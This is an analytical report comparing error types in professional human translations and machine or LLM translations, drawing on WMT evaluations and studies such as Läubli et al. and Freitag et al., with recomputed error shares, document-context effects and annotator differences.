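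Other professional translators reached much the same conclusion when they compared H_B with the machine's output without knowing which was which. Läubli and colleagues had some of them judge whole articles for accuracy and others for fluency. On accuracy, they preferred H_B in 50% of cases and the machine in 41%, which is not a significant difference. On fluency, they preferred H_B in 61% and the machine in 18%.

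*Sentence Level Human Translation Quality Estimation with Attention-based Neural Networks* (2020) found a similar pattern with less experienced translators. It compared 42 translations by trainees with 42 by commercial systems, all from English into Chinese. Mistranslation, omission, awkward style and unidiomatic wording were the most common errors on both sides. The researchers then analysed which errors tended to occur together. Most of the machine translations were distinguished by misuse of language, such as bad grammar, and the trainees' translations more by failure to convey the content. One trainee, translating a passage about pigs bred for organ donation, left out that they were genetically engineered. One system translated "rivers of daffodils" as something like "daffodils in blossom daffodils".

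### The error mix

Läubli and colleagues compared the translations one category at a time but did not compare their mixes of errors. We calculated the shares below from their counts, dividing the number of marks in each category by the total for that translation.

| Share of marks (%) | H_A | H_B | MT_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect words | 39.5 | 29.4 | 35.9 |
| Missing words | 28.7 | 39.0 | 23.6 |
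| Names | 12.4 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Collocation | 11.6 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Word order | 0.8 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| Context | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Factoids, repetition, unknown words | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

A simple way to measure how far apart two mixes are is to take the difference in share for each category, add up the differences and halve the total:

distance = ½ × (sum of the differences in share, ignoring plus and minus signs)

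The distance is the percentage of one translation's marks that would have to change category for its mix to match the other's. H_A and the machine differ by 3.7 points for incorrect words, 5.1 for missing words, 0.3 for names, 0.2 for collocation, 6.4 for word order, 0.4 for context, 1.8 for factoids and 0.1 for repetition. These differences add up to 18 points, and the distance is half of that, 9 points.

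| Pair | Distance, main categories | Distance with incorrect and missing words each split in two |
|---|---|---|
| H_A and MT_1 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| H_A and H_B | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| H_B and MT_1 | 16.5 | 21.9 |

The two professional translations, H_A and H_B, differ more in their mix of errors than H_A and the machine do, and splitting the two largest categories widens the gap. Most of the difference between H_A and H_B comes from missing content. The machine's mix resembles H_A's because the machine made between one and a half and two times as many errors in each of the five most common categories, so each category's share stayed about the same. Apart from word order, the machine's errors differed from H_A's mainly in number.

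The sample is so small that two translations with the same underlying mix of errors would typically be 9 or 10 points apart by chance for the main categories and 11 or 12 for the finer ones. This estimate treats every mark as independent, which is only roughly true. The distance between H_A and the machine is no larger than chance would produce. The distance between H_A and H_B clearly exceeds chance only for the finer categories.

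The counts are of sentences rather than errors, so wrong words make up more than 36% of the machine's errors if its bad sentences often had several wrong words.

In the two largest rows, incorrect words and missing words, the two subtypes add up exactly to the row total for all three translations. If the totals counted sentences, no sentence could have had both a wrong meaning and a wrong grammatical form. That is hard to believe, since 48 of the machine's 150 sentences had one and 37 had the other. Either the annotator chose only one subtype per sentence, or the totals count some sentences twice.

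H_A may also resemble the machine because some of its errors came from machine translation rather than from a human translator. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined Microsoft's human translation and found mistakes they did not expect from a professional, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". They suspected that the translator was inexperienced or that the text was poorly corrected machine output.

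Microsoft's own data give some evidence against this. Hassan and colleagues compared Google Translate's output with each human version using BLEU, which automatically scores shared words and phrases from 0 to 100. Google's output scored 47.0 against the version that people had made by correcting it, but only 17.7 against H_A. Microsoft's online translator scored 17.1 against H_A. The translators could have used some other tool, but H_A does not look like a lightly corrected version of either service's output.

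*Beyond Human-Only* (2024) later compared English-to-German first drafts by people and machines and also found similar distributions of error types and severities. Accuracy errors were the main source of major errors for both people and machines.

### Why Microsoft's own count was so much lower

Hassan and colleagues had already counted errors in the output of the same system, in what they called a preliminary analysis of 500 random sentences. Their results look nothing like the 2020 ones:

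| Marks per 100 sentences of the same system's output | Hassan and colleagues | Läubli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect words | 7.6 | 56.7 |
| Ungrammatical | 6.3 | No such category |
| Missing words | 5.5 | 37.3 |
| Names | 4.4 | 20.0 |
| Word order | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| Factoids | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Collocation | 0.2 | 18.0 |
| Word repetition | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Context | No such category | 8.0 |
| All marks | 25.8 | 158.0 |

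Hassan and colleagues found errors in fewer than 26% of sentences, even assuming that no sentence had more than one type of error, while the 2020 count found errors in 79%. They probably labelled 458 sentences, because their percentages correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 458 but not out of 500. For example, 7.64% is 35 sentences out of 458. This makes little difference to the comparison.

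Part of the gap comes from the choice of sentences. Hassan and colleagues sampled the whole test set, half of which was originally written in English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier to translate again. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's crowd ratings, they found that the machine scored over six points higher on the half that came from English, while the human translation gained very little. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if the machine had made no errors in that half and errors in 79% of the sentences in the other half, about 39% of all the sentences would still contain errors.

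The 2020 annotator also saw whole articles, while Hassan and colleagues did not describe who their annotators were or how much they saw. Context helps to expose some errors, especially in names. But leaving out name and context errors would still leave 76 of the 150 sentences (51%) with an error, even if the sentences with those errors had no others. This is only a rough test, because context may have made some of the other errors easier to notice.

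Much of the remaining difference is probably due to how strict the annotators were. The largest gap in the table is in collocation, where Microsoft's annotators marked errors in one sentence of 458 and the 2020 annotator marked them in 27 of 150. Collocation errors are word combinations that a reader can understand but a native speaker would not use, so an annotator looking for clear mistakes can easily let them pass. The gap is much smaller for names, about five to one, where it is easier to say what is right.

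Annotators differ a great deal in where they draw this line. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), separate rounds of human annotators marked the same translated web texts, and their agreement on which segments had no errors was only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because of such differences, comparing human errors counted in one study with machine errors counted in another can mislead. The 2020 annotator, who judged all three translations by one standard, found errors in 54% of the sentences in H_A, a professional translation, and found them nearly one and a half times as often in the machine's output. Comparing that 54% with Microsoft's figure of at most 26% for its own machine would instead suggest that the machine made errors half as often as a professional.

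The error mix also depends on the annotator. Two teams annotated output from the same Microsoft system, and their error mixes differ by about 20 points even when incorrect, missing and ungrammatical words are grouped together to allow for the teams' different ways of classifying bad grammar. That is more than the 16.5-point difference between H_B and the machine in the 2020 count.

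## Which errors show only when the whole document is read?

The errors that show only across sentences are mostly wrong pronouns, names and terms that change partway through a text, shifts between formal and informal speech, and mistakes in handling words that the original left out. They counted against machines in 2018 because the leading systems then translated one sentence at a time. Large language models can now read a whole document, and they seem to translate better when they do. However, their pronouns have not improved as much, and inconsistency barely affects the score when documents are scored in the usual way.

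### Kinds of context error

One article in the 2018 test set is about the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, a woman. Its Chinese text says, roughly word for word, that Zhang Binbin "and family" spend little time together. English normally needs a possessive before "family", but the Chinese phrase doesn't indicate Zhang's sex. Läubli and colleagues show that Microsoft's system wrote "his family", and a little later "their hard work" and "their parents". Both human translations use "her". Someone who read only the first English phrase would find nothing wrong with "his".

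The Chinese source omits the pronoun, so this is also a case of ellipsis, where a writer leaves out something the reader can infer. English has other kinds of ellipsis. If one person asks "Did she sell the car?" and another answers "She did", a translator into a language with no equivalent of "did" has to take the verb from the question. A system given only the answer has to guess the verb.

A translation can get names and terms wrong by changing them within a document. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) gives an example from a six-sentence article about a new app. Microsoft's human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". "Twitter" is wrong in any context, but a reader who saw only "WeChat Move" might accept it.

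Register is the level of formality. In German, two characters who call each other *du* should not switch to the formal *Sie* in the next line without a reason. Korean marks politeness in its verb endings, so almost every sentence can contain a register error. Cohesion is how sentences connect, through words such as "however" and "so". The human translations in the 2018 articles used more suitable connecting words than the machine translations did. An earlier sentence may also be the only clue to which meaning of an ambiguous word is right.

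### Sentences against whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk found the WeChat example while testing whether Microsoft's parity result depended on showing raters one sentence at a time. They compared the same system's output with the same professional translation, H_A, using only articles first written in Chinese, which averaged about eight sentences. Professional translators saw the two English versions side by side and picked the better one or called a tie. Four judged accuracy with the Chinese text in view, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each judged 50 whole articles and 104 isolated sentences.

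| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Human wins, ties left out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | 86 of 189 | 0.244 |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | 104 of 178 | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | 106 of 172 | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | 99 of 143 | below 0.001 |

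The p-values come from sign tests, which ignore ties and give the chance of a split at least this uneven if raters had no real preference. On accuracy, raters who saw isolated sentences leaned towards the machine translation, though not significantly, while those who saw whole articles significantly preferred the human translation. On fluency, both groups preferred the human translation. The share of raters' judgements favouring the machine on fluency was also about ten points lower with whole articles, but this raised the share of ties rather than the share favouring the human translation.

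A significant result in one setting but not the other does not prove that the settings differ. Comparing the two accuracy splits directly gives a p-value of about 0.01, which supports a real effect of context. The calculation assumes that all judgements are independent, but pairs of raters judged the same texts.

Two of the four raters had seen articles that their isolated sentences came from, so the researchers excluded their sentence judgements. The 49.5% for sentences therefore comes from two raters, while the 37.0% for articles comes from all four. The two raters counted in both settings chose the machine for 49.5% of sentences and 36% of articles, so the drop does not come from comparing different groups of raters. The two whose sentence judgements were excluded chose it for about 37% of sentences and 38% of articles. They may have rated the sentences more strictly because they knew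 the articles, or they may have been stricter raters in general.

The effect did not repeat with H_B. Translators preferred H_B to the machine on accuracy by 50% to 41% for whole articles and by 46.6% to 34.6% for isolated sentences. Seeing the whole article therefore gave H_B no extra advantage, perhaps because it had faults of its own that still looked like faults in context.

WMT's 2019 evaluation of English-to-Czech translation, which Läubli and colleagues cite in their 2020 paper, provides better support. It included a system that had outscored the human translation a year earlier. This time, the human translation led that system on average standardised scores by 11–22% when raters scored isolated segments, 24% when they scored segments with the document in view, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

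### Why the Context category looks small

Errors that show only when the whole document is read look rare in the 150-sentence count, where the Context category includes 6 sentences in H_A, 9 in H_B and 12 in the machine translation. Even a gap as large as the one between 6 and 12 would arise by chance about one time in five.

But the annotator put an error in another category if one fitted, as with the "Python" festival. For example, an ambiguous word translated in the wrong sense would count as an incorrect word. No other category fitted Zhang Binbin's "his", so it counted as Context.

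If every name error were due to missing context, adding them to the context category would give totals of at most 22 sentences for H_A, 28 for H_B and 42 for the machine. The real figures must be well below that, since many names were simply wrong and a few sentences may appear in both counts. Including ambiguous words would raise the figures. The machine's total for context errors could plausibly be double the published 12, but the data don't show whether it is.

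The professional translators also made a few errors that only a reader of the whole article would catch, even though they had the full text.

### Systems that translate whole documents

Sentence-by-sentence translation was still common in research well after 2018. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of translation with LLMs, reports that most approaches work this way, and that they often fail on pronouns and ellipsis and produce inconsistent text. Evaluations have moved beyond single sentences, however, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that the organisers gave systems whole documents of several paragraphs.

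LLMs seem to translate better when they work on longer stretches of text. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs, either segment by segment or in stretches of up to about 2,000 words. An LLM judge marked errors in the style of MQM and scored each translation out of 100. All nine models scored higher on the long stretches, by between 4 and 17 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 83.4 to 90.0, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 47.9 to 64.8.

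It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from fixing context errors. The judge's overall score does not separate them out, and a second measure, based on word overlap with a human translation, rose for five of the models and fell for four. Tan and colleagues also note that LLMs tend to leave out content when a document gets too long.

In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2025) tested nine LLMs and two older encoder-decoder systems. The LLMs translated documents better overall but were not correspondingly better at pronouns. The researchers also corrupted the surrounding text, reasoning that a system that really uses context should do worse when the context is wrong. They concluded that LLMs need further training that directs them to the relevant parts of the context. The models they tested are now well over a year old, and the finding may not hold for the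 strongest systems of late 2026.

### Do evaluators record inconsistency?

If annotators do not record context errors, a good score for a document is little evidence that it has none. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested this with deliberately inconsistent documents. They started with English-to-Korean translations of news, social media posts and literature, produced by nine systems and one human translator. In a "mixed" document, the segments stay in order but come from different translations, so politeness, terms and the forms of names can change from one segment to the next.

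Ten professional translators then used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which has no error categories. Two of them judged each segment in each setting: alone, in its original document and in a mixed document.

| Average result | Segment alone | Original document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0–100) | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
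| Segments with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |

The mixed documents did not score lower, although they should have. Fourteen automatic measures, some designed for whole documents, also did not distinguish the two kinds of document.

In a separate check, raters saw the same passage in its original and mixed forms and chose which one read like the work of a single translator. They picked the original 87.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that annotators can perceive inconsistency but that ESA gives them no way to record it, because every score and highlighted error belongs to one segment. Telling annotators to look for inconsistency may not be enough. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* gives LLM judges a prompt, adapted from the ESA guidelines, that asks for particular attention to consistency across the whole document.

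In the English-to-Korean data, showing evaluators the whole document raised the scores of human and machine translations by similar amounts, from 89.2 to 91.8 for the human translation and from 89.6 to 92.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best machine. In 2018, by contrast, evaluating whole articles had improved H_A's results relative to the machine's. Gemini's documents may now be as coherent as a person's, or ESA may be unable to detect the difference. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

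The finding is limited because Kim and colleagues tested only one language pair and one method. An MQM scheme with its own category for inconsistency might work better. Annotators may also be better at recording wrong pronouns, because mixing segments does not create them.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that makes a separate pass for consistency. The pass changed 10.1% of 26,885 scores, but no system's average rank moved by more than 0.2. This hints that inconsistency is widespread and not mainly a fault of weaker systems. However, there were no human judgements to check the scores against, so the judge could have missed a real difference.

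### When a changed term is not an error

Consistency is harder to judge for terms than for the name of an app. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) compared human translators with four LLMs on texts about language technology, translated from English into French. The human translators varied their terms more than the LLMs did in academic prose, often because the meaning called for it, but less than the LLMs did in transcripts of talks. Counting every change of term as an error would therefore make the human translators of academic papers look worse than the LLMs, partly because of changes that were justified.

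*TermJudge* (2026) tries to separate the two cases by asking an LLM whether each change has a reason. In one talk, a system first translated "dataset" as *ensemble de données* and later switched to *jeu de données*. Both are correct French, but the judge marked the switch as unjustified. It accepted *annotation humaine* for "annotation" because the extra word made the term clearer where it first appeared. Repeating a term can also be an error. If a medical paper alternates between "percutaneous nephrolithotomy" and its abbreviation, a translation that spells it out every time erases the author's distinction.

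According to this judge, unjustified changes affected 1.6% of the terms that four LLMs translated in research papers and 2.2% in talks. Wrong terms were much more common, at 11.7% in papers and 18.6% in talks.

Those low figures depend on a judge that agrees poorly with people about inconsistency. The judge was checked against STEP, a corpus of ten geoscience articles translated from English into French by a system built for whole documents, in which human annotators labelled 3,377 terms. The annotators found 101 terms (about 3%) whose only problem was inconsistency, and the judge flagged four of them. This is partly because the annotators recorded every change between correct translations, justified or not, while the judge looked only for unjustified changes.

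The 3% also leaves out some cases, because a quarter of the terms had more than one label and the analysis kept only the most serious one. A term that was both wrong and inconsistent counted only as wrong. The Context category in the 2020 count left out errors in much the same way.

STEP covers only terms and only one system's output, so it has no human rate to compare with the 3%. The DELA corpus (2021), cited in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), covers a wider range of problems, with documents annotated for context-related issues in general.

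## Do larger studies by professional translators find the same differences?

Larger studies from the NMT period confirm part of the 150-sentence count. Machines made more errors than professional translators overall, but the translators more often added content and, in some language pairs, more often omitted it. The machines' main weakness was different, however. Läubli and colleagues had found the 2018 system clearly behind in grammar and word order, but by 2020 the best systems lost most of their points for mistranslation. All the machine results below come from systems built in 2022 or earlier, nearly all of them NMT, so they describe an earlier generation of systems.

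### Ten translations of each text

The largest of these studies produced the 2021 version of MQM. Freitag and colleagues used WMT's 2020 news test sets, with 1,418 segments in 130 documents for English to German and 2,000 segments in 155 documents for Chinese to English. For each language pair they collected ten translations, including those by the top systems in that year's competition. Three of the German translations and two of the English ones were human. One of the human German translations, called Human-P, was a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing human translation as much as they could, changing both the vocabulary and the sentence structure.

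Six professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, worked on each language pair. Three marked each segment, and the researchers rotated the documents so that every possible group of three got a share. Annotators could read the whole document and saw all ten translations of it in random order, without knowing where each came from. The earlier 150-sentence count used one annotator and one machine translation system.

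### Human translations came first

Every human translation had fewer error points per segment than every machine translation, and the differences were statistically significant.

| Error points per segment | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 (the paraphrase) | 3.43 and 3.62 |
| Best machine translation | 2.02 | 5.03 |
| Worst machine translation | 2.99 | 5.85 |

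From Chinese into English, almost the whole gap between human and machine translations came from major errors. Both lost about the same number of points per segment for minor errors, 0.74 and 0.82 for the two human translations and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the machines. For major errors, the human translations lost 2.71 and 2.81 points, while the machines lost at least 4.26. Each major error counts for five points, so people made roughly one in every two segments and machines nearly one in every segment. From English into German, people made fewer major errors and fewer minor errors than the machines.

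WMT's own raters had ranked the same translations differently. They put one of the German human translations first, but another fourth and the paraphrase last of ten. They scored only one human translation from Chinese and ranked it last of nine. Researchers and translators rated the German, while crowd workers rated the English by comparing it with another human translation instead of the Chinese original. A separate group of professional translators, whom Freitag and colleagues asked for a simple score from 0 to 6, also ranked every human translation above the machine translations. The raters' expertise therefore seems to affect the ranking more than whether they mark individual errors. Crowd workers appear to favour literal translations, which are easier to check.

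The ranking mostly held up when researchers repeated the exercise on new texts. *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021) covered news and TED talks, and most human translations again ranked ahead of the machines. But one of the four German translations of the news scored 1.22, worse than two machines at 1.04 and 1.05. From Chinese into English, the human translations of the news were only slightly ahead, scoring 4.27 and 4.35 against 4.42 for the best machine. On the Chinese TED talks, one human translation came first with 0.42 points and the other came last of fifteen with 5.52. The Chinese text of the talks was a volunteer's translation from English, and the organisers admitted it had some quality problems.

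A year later, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) added social media posts, online shopping texts and conversations. One of the two German human translations scored 0.91, worse than a machine translation at 0.79. The organisers rechecked that human translation and confirmed that it contained errors. A professional translation therefore does not always beat the best system, even when professionals do the judging.

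### Which errors cost the most

The category results from the 2020 test sets show where the human translations were better. The "people" columns average the two ordinary human translations in each pair and leave out the paraphrase. The "machines" columns average all the systems, seven into German and eight into English.

| Error points per segment | People, English to German | Machines | Ratio | People, Chinese to English | Machines | Ratio |
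|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.296 | 1.285 | 4.3 | 1.687 | 3.218 | 1.9 |
| Omission | 0.070 | 0.091 | 1.3 | 0.646 | 0.505 | 0.8 |
| Addition | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Grammar | 0.097 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.381 | 0.442 | 1.2 |
| Spelling | 0.030 | 0.039 | 1.3 | 0.107 | 0.071 | 0.7 |
| Awkward style | 0.146 | 0.299 | 2.0 | 0.122 | 0.182 | 1.5 |
| Unsuitable terminology | 0.061 | 0.193 | 3.2 | 0.139 | 0.221 | 1.6 |
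| Name format | Not listed | Not listed | – | 0.250 | 0.505 | 2.0 |
| Inconsistency | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.7 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 3.3 |
| Garbled segments | 0.003 | 0.083 | 28.3 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 3.9 |
| All categories | 0.829 | 2.408 | 2.9 | 3.525 | 5.327 | 1.5 |

Mistranslation accounted for 63% of the gap between human and machine translation from English into German, and 85% from Chinese into English. Additions were the only sizeable category in which people did worse than machines in both language pairs. People also did worse on omissions and spelling when translating from Chinese. Freitag and colleagues link many of the spelling errors to the formatting and capitalisation of names, which is difficult in this language pair.

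The results for Chinese news are the most directly comparable with the 150-sentence count, in which the 2018 system made significantly more word-choice errors than people in grammar but not in meaning. By 2020, machine translations lost only 1.2 times as many points as human ones for grammar, but 1.9 times as many for mistranslation. The systems had probably become more fluent, but the two studies also used different texts, categories and annotators, which may explain some of the change.

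Some of the ratios rest on very few errors. A garbled segment carries a 25-point penalty, so the human figure of 0.003 from English into German works out to a single mark among about 8,500 ratings. Machines received roughly 100 such marks in nearly 30,000 ratings. They did produce more garbled segments, but their rate would have been 14 times the human rate instead of 28 if annotators had marked one more human translation as garbled. Machines also had over three times as many points as humans for inconsistency when translating from Chinese, which fits with systems that translate one sentence at a time, but the category makes up less than 1% of either side's total.

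The machine systems also differed from one another, which their average doesn't show. From English into German, the system from Tohoku University and its partners was the most accurate machine but average in fluency. The European Commission's eTranslation was excellent in fluency but less accurate. The two best-scoring German systems lost slightly fewer points for omission than people did.

### The error mix

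The category points also give the error mix, which Freitag and colleagues did not publish separately for people and machines.

| Share of error points (%) | People, English to German | Machines | People, Chinese to English | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 35.7 | 53.4 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Omission | 8.4 | 3.8 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Addition | 8.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| All accuracy errors | 55.1 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
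| All fluency errors | 18.1 | 13.3 | 15.2 | 11.1 |
| Everything else | 26.8 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 18.5 |

The accuracy rows include text left untranslated, which makes up 3% to 4% of the points from English into German.

From Chinese into English, accuracy errors take almost the same share of the points for people and machines, 69% and 70%, but the kinds of accuracy error differ. Omissions and additions together make up about 31% of people's accuracy points in that pair and 14% of the machines'. From English into German, the figures are 30% and 8%. Machines more often translated something wrongly. At least from Chinese, these differences are not visible in the totals for accuracy and fluency.

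The human and machine error mixes differ by about 22 points from English into German and 16 from Chinese into English, using the same measure as for the 150-sentence count. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the shares here weight errors by severity, while the earlier ones counted sentences.

In the earlier count, the two professional translations differed more from each other than one of them did from the machine translation. The larger study allows only a rough check of this because its category table merges the two human translators, but it does give each translation separate totals for accuracy and fluency. According to Lim and colleagues, who reused the data, accuracy includes terminology, and fluency includes style and the formatting of names and dates. Accuracy makes up 63%, 64% and 65% of the points for the three human translations into German,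 and between 69% and 76% for the seven machine translations. For translations from Chinese, it makes up 73% for both human translations and 74% to 76% for the machine translations.

So the human translations were very similar to one another in this respect. In the 150-sentence count, accuracy categories made up 68% of the marks that clearly concern accuracy or fluency for one professional translation and 81% for the other. The second translator's many omissions may have been unusual, but we can't tell from the merged table whether both of the 2020 translators from Chinese left things out equally often.

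### English to Czech: a machine that was more accurate than the agency

In one comparison, the machine translation was more accurate than the professional one. *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova et al., 2020) studied CUBBITT, an NMT system from Charles University in Prague that translated each sentence independently. At WMT 2018, raters who saw isolated sentences had scored it significantly higher than a professional agency's Czech translation. Popel and colleagues had people judge the same translations again with the English article in view.

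Six professional translators, each with at least eight years' experience, scored both versions from 0 to 10. On accuracy, they scored CUBBITT higher in 49% of sentences and the agency higher in 33%. On fluency, they scored the agency higher in 64% and CUBBITT higher in 23%. They also preferred the agency's version overall. Non-professionals agreed with them on accuracy and fluency but rated the two versions about equal overall, apparently because they gave less weight to fluency.

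Three of the professionals and three of the non-professionals then sorted the errors in 405 sentences into eight types. They also flagged any sentence that was wrong because of its context. The table gives the share of sentences with at least one error of each type.

| Sentences with an error (%) | Agency translation | CUBBITT |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of meaning | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| Omission of meaning | 26.4 | 5.7 |
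| Shift of meaning | 27.2 | 20.2 |
| Other accuracy errors | 26.9 | 23.7 |
| Grammar | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Spelling | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Other fluency errors | 31.4 | 49.9 |
| Wrong because of context | 5.2 | 11.7 |

CUBBITT did worse than the agency on the eighth type, ambiguous words, and its share of sentences with these errors was about six percentage points higher. All the differences are statistically significant.

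The examples suggest that human and machine errors have different causes. The agency's translator dropped "Scottish" from a sentence about a golfer's first Scottish appearance since 2013, which made it seem that the golfer had not played in public since then. In an article about politics, the translator rendered "conservation groups" as "conservative groups". Popel and colleagues attribute these errors to inattention or time pressure. CUBBITT's errors came more from choosing the wrong sense. It translated "then we have a fight", said of a boxing match, as a quarrel, and it referred to a female cousin as male, although the article made her sex clear.

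These results agree with those of Freitag and colleagues on additions, and with their Chinese results on omissions. They disagree on overall accuracy, since the German and English human translations in the larger study were much more accurate than the machine translations. One likely reason is that the table above counts a small addition as much as a serious mistranslation, while MQM scores separate minor errors from major ones. Another is that Popel and colleagues had only one human translation, from an agency that added meaning in almost a quarter of the sentences even though it was supposed to translate literally where possible.

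The following year, WMT's organisers explicitly told the translation company not to add or remove information. CUBBITT was again the best machine into Czech, but it scored 86.9 against 91.2 for the human translation. That evaluation gave only one overall score, so it can't show whether the instruction removed the machine's lead in accuracy. In both years, CUBBITT's overall score was about 95% of the human translation's.

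Popel and colleagues also tested whether people could tell human and machine translations apart. Each participant judged 100 single sentences, about half of them translated by a machine. With Google Translate's output, 15 of 16 participants did significantly better than chance. With CUBBITT's, only 6 of 15 did, and the nine who did not included three professional translators. Human and machine translations could therefore contain different mixes of errors even if readers can't reliably tell them apart from single sentences.

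### Do people trade accuracy for fluency?

Some of the additions may not be errors. In the paper they published in December 2021, Freitag and colleagues wrote that translators may add words for fluency or clarity that the matching source sentence does not support on its own but that are accurate in context. Annotators may therefore be comparing source and translation too strictly, segment by segment. Freitag and colleagues said the question needed further investigation. Their April preprint had suggested that translators "might be ready to compromise accuracy for fluency in some cases", which could explain both the additions and the omissions, but the published version leaves this out.

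Their scores only weakly support the idea that people trade accuracy for fluency. From Chinese into English, people lost about 0.23 more points per segment than machines for omissions and additions combined. They lost 0.06 fewer for fluency errors and another 0.06 fewer for awkward style, which makes up for about half of the difference. This may understate the benefit to fluency and style, since error marking gives an elegant sentence and a merely correct one the same score of zero. The German paraphrase, whose writers reworded as much as possible, lost more points than the two ordinary translations for both accuracy (0.91 against 0.47 and 0.58) and fluency (0.50 against 0.28 and 0.33).

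The Czech results fit the idea better, since professionals found the agency's version more fluent and less accurate. But some of the agency's errors, such as misreading "conservation" as "conservative", made the translation less accurate without making it more fluent.

Lim and colleagues give a reason to expect some trading by anyone who translates. They start from a rule of probability:

p(translation | source) ∝ p(source | translation) × p(translation)

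The first factor on the right stands for accuracy, because it is high when a reader could recover the source from the translation. The second stands for fluency, because it is high for text that is normal in the target language. A translator normally chooses among a few good candidates for which the left-hand side is about equally high. If the product of the two factors is nearly constant, a candidate that is higher on one must be lower on the other.

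The tradeoff found between accuracy and fluency within single segments appeared in both human learners' translations and machine translations, so it cannot by itself explain why people add and omit more. People may still tend to balance the two differently than machines do. The argument also applies only to translations of similar overall quality, and in the 2020 English-to-German data, people did better than machines on both accuracy and fluency.

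Researchers had earlier suggested the same about machines. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) compared an NMT system with two statistical systems. Annotators marked fluency errors on 188 words of the neural output, compared with 641 and 518 for the statistical systems. They marked omissions on 49 words, compared with 35 and 23. The neural sentences were also slightly shorter on average. The researchers concluded that NMT tended to sacrifice completeness for fluency. In the Chinese-to-English study three years later, the professional translators omitted more than the neural systems did.

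### Errors cluster in hard documents

Freitag and colleagues found that, from English into German, human errors were also spread more evenly across documents than machine errors. Human translations scored around one point per segment, the equivalent of one minor error, on nearly every document. Machine translations came close to that on some documents and were much worse on others. The different systems mostly struggled with the same documents, so the difficulty came more from the source text than from any one system's design. A system's average score for translation into German is therefore a poor guide to how well it will translate a particular article.

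From Chinese into English, the pattern was less clear. People still scored better on most documents, but their errors varied between documents much as the machines' did. Freitag and colleagues first suspected that the "human" translations were corrected machine output, which would explain the similarity. They ruled this out because the translators had no machine translation to correct, only software that stores and reuses earlier human translations. Another possible reason is that most of the texts came from Chinese government news pages, whose formal style may be hard for anyone to translate into English.

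The subject of a text may matter too. Popel and colleagues found that CUBBITT did best against the agency on business and politics and worst on entertainment and art, and that its fluency was also weak on sport. They had only 53 articles, too few for firm conclusions about subjects. In WMT's 2022 data, the human translation from English into Russian scored better than every machine on news, social media and conversations, but seven of the fifteen machines beat it on online shopping texts. One annotator judged all the shopping texts, so the effect of the subject is hard to separate from that person's standards.

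## How do the errors of large language models compare with those of professional translators?

The best large language models now make about as few errors as the professional translators whose work WMT evaluates, and in many language pairs they make fewer. WMT's recent data show little about the kinds of error, because its annotators now mostly mark errors without categorizing them. The most direct comparison by category dates from 2024 and tested a version of GPT-4 that is now three years old. That model was weaker than human translators at grammar and names, and it often translated too literally. The human translators more often added or invented content.

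### Where human translations rank

Translations that people made from scratch came first of 44 entries in an unofficial ranking of WMT's 2026 evaluation. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) calculated the ranking in *In the Blind* from the human judgements that WMT released. It covers sixteen language pairs, only six of which had a human translation, and annotators did not judge all the entries on the same texts.

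WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to correct machine output that year. These post-edited translations ranked eighth, behind six machine entries, when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, but second when they averaged within each document first. The second method gives more weight to spoken texts, each of which is a single segment, and people did comparatively well on those.

The human lead over the best machines was probably small, because another machine system trailed both by similar margins. That system, entered by Kanojia and colleagues, chose one of several machine translations for each document. It scored 5.7 points out of 100 below the from-scratch human translations on the segments they shared, and 5.9 points below the average of six of the strongest machine entries on the segments it shared with them. The two sets of segments were different, so the comparison is indirect.

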